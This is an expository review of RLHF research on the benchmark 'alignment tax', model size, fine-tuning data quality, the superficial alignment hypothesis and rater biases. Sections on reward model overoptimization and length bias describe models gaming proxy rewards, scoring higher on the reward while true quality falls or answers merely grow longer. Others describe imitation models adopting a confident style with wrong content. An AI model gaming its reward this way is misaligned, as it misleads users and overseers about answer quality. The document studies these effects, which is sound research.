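Ouyang and colleagues saw clear losses when they trained InstructGPT with RLHF alone. Scores fell on SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, and on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. They also fell on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and on French-to-English translation.

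The usual penalty for moving away from the supervised model did not prevent this. One likely reason is that training measures the penalty on the model's answers to customers' requests. A model can stay close to its old self there and still drift on French news articles. So the researchers added a second term, which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. The full objective was

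E_RL[ r(x, y) − β log( p_tuned(y | x) / p_supervised(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log p_tuned(x) ]

The first part is the objective from the Reddit experiment, with customers' prompts in place of posts. In the second part, which grows as the tuned model gives x a higher probability, x is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. E averages over prompts and answers in the first part and over passages in the second, and γ is the second part's weight.

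OpenAI called the method PPO, after its reinforcement learning algorithm, when it left out the second part (γ = 0), and PPO-ptx when it included that part. The InstructGPT models are the PPO-ptx versions.

The added term reduced the performance losses on all the datasets. The tuned model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on DROP, SQuAD's second version and translation. Among the values of γ the researchers tried, one reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP while reducing the reward very little. Increasing β instead lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores on those two benchmarks.

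Raters' preferences for PPO and PPO-ptx models were similar, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes on prompts written for GPT-3. OpenAI could therefore recover much of the lost benchmark performance while keeping similar ratings, but it could not have detected the loss from raters' choices alone.

### Why small models paid more

In Anthropic's family of models, the effect of RLHF on test scores depended on size. Bai and colleagues tested the models before and after RLHF on seven sets of questions about general knowledge, science, common sense and story completion, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The small models scored much lower after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some. TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, was the only test on which the large models did not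 improve.

Programming showed the same pattern. Anthropic applied its ordinary conversational RLHF, which contained almost no code, to models with extra training on Python. On HumanEval, the small models got worse and the large ones got better. The gains were modest, and giving the largest untuned code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. That suggests RLHF mostly helped the model recognize what the test required and taught it little about programming.

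One possible cause is forgetting. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were much less likely to lose old abilities during new training. A larger model may have enough capacity to learn how an assistant should behave while keeping what it learned before.

Forgetting can't fully explain the tax, because Askell and colleagues had already seen one without any training. When they put their prompt of 14 conversations before two sets of programming tasks, the small models did significantly worse, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models hadn't forgotten anything. The 4,600 words of unrelated conversation apparently confused them. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every size.

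The question format also exaggerated the contrast. In the multiple-choice tests, Anthropic listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues warn that the resulting sudden jump in scores is arguably misleading. They add that the feedback came from 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

RLHF can still lower the benchmark scores of large models. InstructGPT, with up to 175 billion parameters, lost points under plain RLHF. OpenAI and Anthropic used different requests, training stages and benchmarks, and any of these could explain why their results disagree. Anthropic's results do show that findings from small models can be wrong for large ones. A researcher who had studied only the smaller half of Anthropic's model family would have concluded that RLHF damages language models.

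### Do larger models gain less from the same reward model?

Bai and colleagues' parallel lines suggest that RLHF helps every size about equally. Two later studies found smaller gains for larger models.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices and then tuned language models against the imitations. With this arrangement they could follow the true quality of the answers throughout training without paying anyone to read them. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed approximately

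R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. At first the score rises with d, much as in Anthropic's runs. Later the β term wins and true quality falls, even though the imitation reward model reports steady improvement. The pattern matches what OpenAI had seen with human raters in its summarization work.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters tuned against the same reward model. The larger model scored higher overall but gained less from the tuning. It did not exploit the reward model's errors any more than the smaller one did, and both reached their best true score at about the same distance from their starting points. The comparison covered only two sizes, and the true scores came from a "gold" model that only roughly approximated human preferences.

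Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, reached a similar conclusion with more recent models, which they tested on benchmarks rather than with human raters. With a fixed reward model, larger models benefited less from RLHF. A larger reward model brought modest gains. They concluded that additional computing power improves models less in RLHF than in base training.

Several explanations could reconcile this with Anthropic's result. A larger model starts with better answers, so it has less to correct, and a fixed reward model may be unable to detect improvements beyond a certain level. "Roughly parallel" also allows for a modest difference, especially over a range of sizes as wide as Anthropic's. The three studies also measured improvement in different ways.

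For ratings, the practical consequence is easy to work out. If a large base model leads a small one by S points, and tuning adds T_large and T_small points respectively, the lead after tuning is

S + T_large − T_small

If a large model leads a small one by 100 points, and tuning adds 300 points to the small model and 260 to the large one, the lead shrinks to 60 points and the large model's expected win rate falls from 64% to 59%. For a small model to overtake a larger one, the same tuning would have to help it more by a margin greater than the original lead. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report a difference anywhere near that large.

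### The tax after 2025

The early studies measured how much benchmark performance a model lost in the training that followed base training. Since 2025, these later stages have been a major source of benchmark gains. Developers now use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a program sets the reward instead of a model of human preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this kind of training alone raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 15.6% to 71%, a much larger change than the gains and losses of 2022.

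A base model is therefore no longer a very useful baseline for measuring the tax, since almost any current assistant will beat its own base model on hard reasoning tasks. A tax could still exist as a trade-off within the later stages of training. Training that makes answers more pleasant might produce less accuracy than the same effort put into checkable problems, while training on checkable problems might produce lower ratings. Detecting this would require two versions of one model trained with different mixtures of the two, and a developer rarely releases both.

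### Google's tiers in November 2026

For current commercial models, product tiers are the nearest substitute for a family like Anthropic's. Google released several Gemini 4 models within seven weeks in the fall of 2026. Hydrogen is the most likely of them to be small. LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) reports that it replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google's announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), describes it as fast and cost-efficient. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) measured Neon at about 110 tokens per second and Carbon at 57. Neon may be faster because it uses fewer parameters at a time, but different hardware could have the same effect.

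The Arena scores below are for the week of 16 to 22 November and come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The index is from Artificial Analysis, and the prices are Google's standard rates per million tokens of input and output.

| Model | Arena score | Benchmark index | Standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 60 | $4 / $20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ± 9 | 60 | $3 / $15 |
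| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,490 | 54 | $1.50 / $7.50 |

Some of the reported prices are promotional or special rates, so they need to be compared with care. IT之家 lists Carbon at $2 and $10, a launch discount that ran until 30 November, and Neon at $1.50 and $7.50, half the standard rate. *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, shows the same Neon figures as a cheaper "flex" rate. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives those figures as Hydrogen's normal price, so anyone using them to judge size would place Neon and Hydrogen in the same tier. Carbon's discount also distorts comparisons between companies. Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Carbon on Arena's list but only twice as much at Carbon's standard rate.

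Carbon leads Hydrogen by 37 points, so people should prefer its answer in about 55% of comparisons that don't end in a tie, compared with 50% for equally rated models. Hydrogen costs three-eighths as much per token.

Carbon leads Hydrogen by 6 points on the benchmark index, 60 to 54. Hydrogen's score comes from an engineer's blog, Aleinikov's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and is less certain than the other two figures. Carbon's score rose from 59 at its launch in late October, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), to 60 three weeks later. The 6-point gap is much larger than that change, so Hydrogen is the weakest of the three on benchmarks as well as in votes.

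The index and Arena agree less closely about Neon. At the "High" setting Neon matches Carbon on the index, and with more reasoning it reaches 61, yet it trails Carbon by 14 points on Arena. If the two margins of error are independent, the margin on the difference is about 13 points, so Carbon's lead is barely distinguishable from chance. On Arena's separate board for web design and front-end programming, Carbon leads by 4 points, well within the margins of error. Neon may be a little less pleasant in ordinary conversation, or there may be no real difference.

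Arena's voters rated Argon, the first of the Gemini 4 models, 30 points above Hydrogen, which gives Argon an expected win rate of 54%. Yet Riley (2026), in *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon*, relayed a claim that Hydrogen, the cheaper model, was the stronger one. A newer small model can beat an older large one on the tests its developer cares about and still lose more votes than it wins.

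Unlike Anthropic's experiments, these comparisons are not controlled. Google has not shown that the tiers received the same training, and the later releases could have benefited from improvements made in between. The amount of reasoning also differs. LeMagIT criticizes Hydrogen for using too many tokens, mostly because of its long chains of thought, so a smaller model may make up for some of its size by reasoning longer. Neon's reasoning setting is uncertain, since IT之家 lists all three models at "High" but Arena's own overview labels Neon "xHigh". More reasoning doesn't always help. On one test of reading complex documents, Neon scored 33.4% at "High" and 28% at "xHigh".

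### Size and algorithmic progress

Comparisons within one generation of models leave out the improvement between generations, much of which has not come from size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that growth in model capabilities in recent years has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same amount of computation. He added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have typically guessed too high.

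The statement concerns capabilities and not preference ratings, and training computation is not the same thing as size. A common rule of thumb connects the two:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 1 trillion parameters could therefore train on about 17 trillion tokens within 10^26 operations, and a model half that size could train on twice as many. The price-based estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, was 46 trillion parameters. If its training stayed below the limit, a model that large could have trained on only about 360 billion tokens, fewer than Anthropic used to train its 52-billion-parameter model in 2021. That would mean either that the estimate is far too high or that the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each piece of text.

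## How far can better fine-tuning data make up for a smaller model?

Good fine-tuning data can bring a small model's preference ratings close to those of a much larger one. It improves benchmark scores less, except where the data teaches the skill the benchmark tests. Most of the evidence dates from 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. University researchers could fine-tune these models, so they could vary either the data or the base model while keeping the other the same. The first projects reached more optimistic conclusions about data than the later ones.

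### Koala

In April 2023 a team at UC Berkeley released Koala, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations from the web. Training took six hours on one server, and a similar run on a cloud service typically cost less than $100. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Koala* that careful work on datasets might do more for safety, accuracy and capability than simply making models larger.

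They trained two versions. Koala-Distill was meant to learn from imitation data, meaning examples copied from a stronger model's output. It used about 30,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, and a collection of answers to about 24,000 questions. But ChatGPT had written only 27,000 of those answers and people had written the other 60,000, so about half of Koala-Distill's examples were not imitation data.

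Koala-All added several public datasets. The largest were about 160,000 rated pairs of answers from Anthropic and 93,000 rated summaries from OpenAI. It also added the 52,000 examples that an earlier OpenAI model had written for training Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot. When a dataset marked one answer as better than another, the researchers trained on both, labeling the better one helpful and the other unhelpful. At test time they asked the model for helpful answers.

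About 100 Mechanical Turk workers compared Koala-All's answers with those of other models, without knowing which model had written each answer. They used 180 prompts from Alpaca's test set and 180 real user requests posted online. Koala-All and Alpaca did about equally well on Alpaca's prompts. On the real requests, raters preferred Koala-All to Alpaca in nearly half of the comparisons and rated it as good or better in 70%. Koala-All tied or beat ChatGPT in more than half of their comparisons.

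Reporting how often a model "at least tied" makes it sound stronger than reporting its win rate would. If Koala had won 30% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 25% and lost 45%, it would have "at least tied" in 55%. With each tie counted as half a win, its win rate would be 42.5%, which would put it about 50 points behind ChatGPT on an Elo-type scale.

Koala-All also did slightly worse than Koala-Distill, although it was trained on far more data. The difference may be due to chance. Geng and colleagues thought it showed how good the ChatGPT conversations were as training data. They also thought a developer might be able to fine-tune an assistant entirely on a stronger model's answers if the requests resembled those of real users.

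The experiment did not test whether better data can make up for a smaller model, because both Koala models had 13 billion parameters. The researchers also removed programming requests, which their raters could not reliably check. They worried, too, that small models pick up the confident style of large ones before they become as accurate.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) cut the amount of data much further in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a research dataset, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. For example, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers that were 1,200 to 4,096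 characters long and not written in the first person.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Because these figures count ties as wins for LIMA, its win rate against GPT-4 with ties counted as half could be anywhere from 21.5% to 43%, which would put it roughly 50 to 225 Elo points behind.

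The fifth opponent provides the cleanest comparison. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-parameter base model on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on 1,000 carefully chosen ones. But LIMA was itself as large as LLaMA models came, so its success is little evidence of whether a small model could catch up with a large one.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effects of data quality, variety and quantity separately. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, and ChatGPT rather than human raters graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

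- **Quality:** Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Variety:** Stack Exchange data, with its wide range of questions, gave significantly better results than the same amount of wikiHow data, in which every request is a "how to" question.
- **Quantity:** Increasing the Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

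The quality test is hard to interpret because the filter removed short answers and first-person answers as well as poorly rated ones. The higher score may partly reflect length and tone, which judge models often favor. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the variety test, since Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in ways other than variety.

Even a few added examples could help if they filled a gap in the fine-tuning data. LIMA's original 1,000 examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed to follow the conversation in 6 of 10 test chats. After the researchers added 30 longer conversations, the share of replies they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%.

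Meta drew a similar lesson when it built its next family of models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, many of which lacked variety and quality, and paid for its own instead, stopping at 27,540. The paper says the results "notably improved" but gives no scores for this comparison. It also reports that data from different suppliers led to markedly different models.

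Meta then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as the ones people had written. It shifted its effort to preference labels and collected more than a million comparisons. It also fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 chat models on the 70-billion-parameter model's best answers, as picked by a reward model. Some of the smaller models' good data therefore depended on Meta having a large model.

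### The Koala team checks the facts

In May 2023 the whole Koala team and Charlie Snell published a much less hopeful study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of those answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

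The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. Fine-tuning on general ChatGPT conversations improved none of the scores and lowered some.

Gudibande and colleagues varied the amount of imitation data and the size of the base model separately. With more data, human ratings soon stopped rising, while benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. With a larger base model, both rose. The smallest model was GPT-2, which is older than the larger LLaMA models, so the gains with model size also reflect better base training. The researchers say they used size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model.

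Fine-tuning models only on a more specialized dataset of 6,000 short questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, gave a different result.

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

*Scores on Natural Questions. ChatGPT scored 31.*

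With the specialized data, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 13-billion one, so here the right data helped more than nearly doubling the model's size. But the 13-billion model gained even more from the same data and stayed ahead by 5 points. Format may partly explain the drop after fine-tuning on general conversations, since the benchmark requires an exact match.

Gudibande and colleagues also measured what the models had learned from ChatGPT's general conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did the same 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. That is nearly as often as two answers from ChatGPT itself matched (83%). The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the model with the most imitation data. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another,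 the imitation model gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

Crowd workers without special knowledge could easily miss such errors. As in the Koala study, the researchers had also left out programming requests, where failures might have been easier to show. The ratings probably reflected how well the answers read, but were a poor guide to whether the answers were true.

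### What a dataset is worth in parameters

Measuring how far better data can make up for a smaller model requires testing many datasets and several model sizes in the same study. Wang, Ivison and colleagues came closest to this in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), where they fine-tuned LLaMA models on 12 public datasets and two mixtures of them. The broader mixture combined human-written and machine-written examples, and they called the models trained on it Tülu.

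The table below compares the best result a 13-billion-parameter model achieved with any of the 14 fine-tuning sets to the score of an untuned model about two and a half times as large.

| Benchmark | 13 billion, untuned | 13 billion, best fine-tuning set | 30 billion, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.3 | 50.6 | 54.6 |
| GSM-8K (school math) | 14.5 | 40.5 | 36.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 39.3 | 43.3 | 49.5 |
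| TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 50.2 | 55.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.6 | 36.6 | 42.8 |

Fine-tuning lifted the smaller model past the larger one only in math. That lead is uncertain because Wang and colleagues used 200 questions, so chance alone could shift either score by about 7 points. On the other four benchmarks, the best data closed between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gap between the two models.

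Even these figures overstate the effect of the data, because they take the best of 14 results for each benchmark, and no single dataset achieved all of them. The dataset that did best on TyDi QA cut the math score from 14.5 to 4. Tuning could also improve the larger model, and the 30-billion-parameter Tülu reached 53 in math. However, Meta had trained the 30-billion base model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the 13-billion one on 1 trillion, so size is not the only difference between them.

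Smaller models benefited more from general fine-tuning. Training on the Tülu mixture raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 13 points and the 65-billion-parameter model's by half a point. Good data can therefore narrow the gap between model sizes without closing it. This resembles the later finding that larger models gain less from RLHF.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of DaVinci003. In this comparison, the choice of fine-tuning data mattered much more than model size. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate ranged from 3.2% for the one with the best MMLU score to 70.5% for the one fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. With ShareGPT data, the win rate was 62.4% at 7 billion parameters and 73.6% at 65 billion.

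When GPT-4 judged the answers, the 7-billion-parameter ShareGPT model did slightly better than the 65-billion-parameter Tülu, which won 61.8% of its comparisons. In math, the smaller model got 9.5% right and the larger one 59%. GPT-4's preferences mostly followed the variety of words in the answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the correlation between win rate and the average number of different tokens was 0.96.

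*How Far Can Camels Go?* says in its abstract that both human and model preferences fail to reflect differences that benchmarks reveal. Its detailed results support this much more strongly for GPT-4's preferences than for people's. Eighteen researchers and students compared three pairs of models on 332 requests, and they could look things up. They preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tülu to the 7-billion one, and ChatGPT to the 65-billion Tülu, in line with the benchmarks. They also corrected GPT-4, which had given the 7-billion Tülu a higher win rate than a 65-billion model fine-tuned only on human-written data. People found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

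These raters were better educated than typical crowd workers and had more reason to check facts, which may explain why they noticed what Gudibande and colleagues' raters missed. This is a guess, because the studies also made different comparisons.

Better data in base training could make up for size more fully than better fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to the 7-billion-parameter versions of the original LLaMA and Llama 2. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, twice as many as the original. Llama 2 averaged 45.7 across all six tests, compared with 38.3 for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 45.2 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Better base training was therefore worth almost a doubling in size, although Meta may have improved more than the amount of text.

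### Good at chat or good at exams

The best fine-tuning data for conversation can be among the worst for exams. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to fine-tune large models with less memory by storing the base model's parameters at low precision and training only a small set of added ones. This let them train more than 1,000 models, including versions of LLaMA on eight datasets.

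They looked most closely at two of these datasets. They used about 9,000 examples from OASST1, which contains conversations written by volunteers, and 450,000 from FLAN v2, the successor to the collection that had done badly against InstructGPT's training data. Models trained on FLAN v2 had the best MMLU scores at every size. But when GPT-4 graded answers to 80 chat prompts, the 65-billion-parameter FLAN v2 model earned only 48% of ChatGPT's score. The OASST1 model of the same size, called Guanaco, earned 99%, and even the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco earned 87%.

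Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a dataset's suitability for the task matters more than its size. FLAN v2, whose examples are more like exam questions than the conversations in OASST1, produced the best MMLU scores of the datasets they tested but the worst chat performance.

The Guanaco models differ in size but were fine-tuned on the same data, so comparing them also shows the effect of size. Human raters and GPT-4 separately compared the models' answers to the 80 prompts, and the researchers turned both sets of choices into Elo scores.

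| Guanaco size | Elo from human raters | Elo from GPT-4 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1,010 | 879 | 36.6 |
| 13 billion | 975 | 913 | 46.4 |
| 33 billion | 1,009 | 992 | 57.0 |
| 65 billion | 1,023 | 1,022 | 62.2 |

People rated the smallest Guanaco model almost level with the largest, which is more than nine times its size. The 13-point gap in their ratings gives the larger model an expected win rate of 52%. When GPT-4 judged the models, the gap was 143 points, which gives an expected win rate of 69%. The two models' MMLU scores differ by more than 25 percentage points.

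Taken at face value, the human ratings are the best evidence that good data can make up for size in ordinary chat, but they are noisy. Raters placed the 13-billion-parameter model below the 7-billion one, which is hard to explain except by chance, and they agreed only moderately. With 80 prompts, a few unusual ones could change the order. The prompts may also have been easy enough for the smallest model to answer well. Dettmers and colleagues found that Guanaco reliably named the capital of Zambia but gave confident wrong answers to more obscure questions.

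### Why fine-tuning might teach mostly form

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain LIMA's success. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small fine-tuning dataset is enough when the base model is good, but no fine-tuning dataset of ordinary size can supply the knowledge and abilities that a weak base model lacks.

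The way supervised fine-tuning works makes this plausible. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the following quantity, given here as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook:

L = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, y is the example answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and P is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing everything before it. L falls as the model gives the example answer a higher probability. Every token counts equally, whether it starts a numbered list or gives a date. But most facts appear only once, while lists, polite openings and summaries recur in many examples, so the changes they cause in the model add up.

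LIMA's fine-tuning examples contained about 750,000 tokens, while its base model was pretrained on 1.4 trillion, nearly two million times as many.

Training a small model to imitate a stronger one may also teach it to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Suppose ChatGPT correctly names an obscure singer's birthplace, and a small model trains on that answer without having learned anything about the singer. Training still rewards the small model for stating a birthplace, and over many such examples it may learn to answer other questions the same way. Gudibande and colleagues, who take this argument from earlier writers, suggest that developers may want to avoid fine-tuning on facts the base model hasn't learned.

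Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence of the hypothesis. They had a tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. At each point in an answer, they checked which tokens the untuned model ranked as most likely. The tuned model's choice matched the untuned model's top token 77.7% of the time and was among its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements mostly involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were more common near the start of an answer.

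This test makes the two models look somewhat more alike than they are. At each step, the base model was given everything the tuned model had already written, including a helpful opening it might never have produced. A few tokens can also change the whole answer. In a 200-token reply, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and replacing just the first word with "sorry" can turn help into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tried working without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three well-written example answers before each request, about 1,000 tokens in all. It works like the few-shot prompt that OpenAI tried with GPT-3. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT graded safety.

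| Base model | Plain request | With URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

*Average scores over six qualities.*

For the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt, which contains three examples, did better than the developer's fine-tuning. With this prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model came within 0.04 points of Meta's tuned 70-billion-parameter model. However, the scale leaves little room to separate the best models, since GPT-4's answers scored only about 4.8. Models with the URIAL prompt remained weak at programming and math, and Lin and colleagues say that developers may still need fine-tuning for those tasks.

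### Where more examples keep helping

LIMA and URIAL mostly tested open-ended chat, where form matters a great deal. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems, and tested both on the GSM-8K math benchmark. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy got 46.5%.

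GPT-4o then judged the two models' answers to the same problems, using LIMA's original instructions for raters. It preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the math copy 0.24% of the time. The LIMA copy's explanations were friendlier, but it was less than a third as accurate as the math copy. On a second task, with questions that take several steps to answer, GPT-4o's preferences did match the models' accuracy. No human raters took part, and people might have judged the math answers differently.

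The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by error type. After 100 examples, the models had largely learned the required format, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. This suggests that fine-tuning taught more than format, since otherwise the improvement should have stopped once the models had learned it.

Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D approximately as

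P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones tuned on the same number of examples, and that their lead often grew as more examples of one task were added. Wang and colleagues found that small models gained most, but they were comparing tuned models with untuned ones after general training. These findings could both hold if a small model gains a lot from learning how to respond at all, and then gains less from further examples.

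### What would count as a new ability?

Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that the base model already knew how to do the math and that the extra examples only taught it to use this knowledge reliably. Critics can reply that being able to do math means doing it reliably. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the dispute to words like "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the original hypothesis left undefined. It also points out that supporters have variously relied on evidence that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough, which don't obviously measure the same thing.

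The 2026 paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under this definition, the question is roughly how much information someone must add to a base model before it performs a task well. A short prompt adds very little and thousands of worked solutions add much more, so the answer can differ by task.

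Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes more than a model's style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated stylistic changes in word choice from the other effects of tuning. Adding only the stylistic changes to a base model was enough to make it safe and reduce toxic language, but it still did clearly worse than the fully tuned model on math problems and TruthfulQA. These results come from automatic tests, so they don't show whether human raters would notice the difference.

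More recent training methods make it harder to argue that training after the base stage changes only style. DeepSeek's base model may already have been able to produce some of the solutions it gave after reinforcement learning, but the tuned model found them far more often, which would matter to a user.

Practical advice has changed less than the theory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still teaches "the LIMA principle", that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones, and recommends that they cover question answering, summarizing, programming, math, creative writing and longer conversations. An even split would give math about 170 examples. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, 100 examples were enough to teach the format, but accuracy was still improving after several thousand.

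## What do raters reward besides correct answers?

A less accurate model can win votes if its answers are longer, better laid out or more confident than its rival's. People notice these qualities immediately but may miss errors, as the ratings of the 2023 imitation models suggested. Later studies have estimated how much each quality affects votes and how much that effect varies among voters.

### Confident wording

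In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark the errors in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

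The error marks also had problems. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that the same model had written to a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, yet the workers also marked them down for factual errors. They apparently formed an overall impression first and let it affect their marks for specific faults.

In a second experiment, researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Crowd workers generally underreported factual errors, most of all in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in the models' ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

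Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that confident wording raises ratings, since better answers may also be worded more confidently. The comparison of error counts is better evidence, although Hosking and colleagues admit that their annotations are not entirely unbiased.

### Length as a shortcut in training

If raters prefer long answers, a reward model can learn to give length even more weight than they do. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length in *A Long Way to Go*. They tuned models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences and compared reward scores before and after tuning, both overall and among answers of similar length. In a separate run, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

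| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human choices | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, Stack Exchange votes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, machine-made preferences | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

*Win rates are against the same model before RLHF.*

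Training for length alone worked about as well as normal RLHF. However, the win rates came from language models imitating human raters, and these models may themselves favor long answers.

Padding alone doesn't explain the result either. Singhal and colleagues also took the longest of eight answers from the model before RLHF. On the general questions, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the trained model from simply repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

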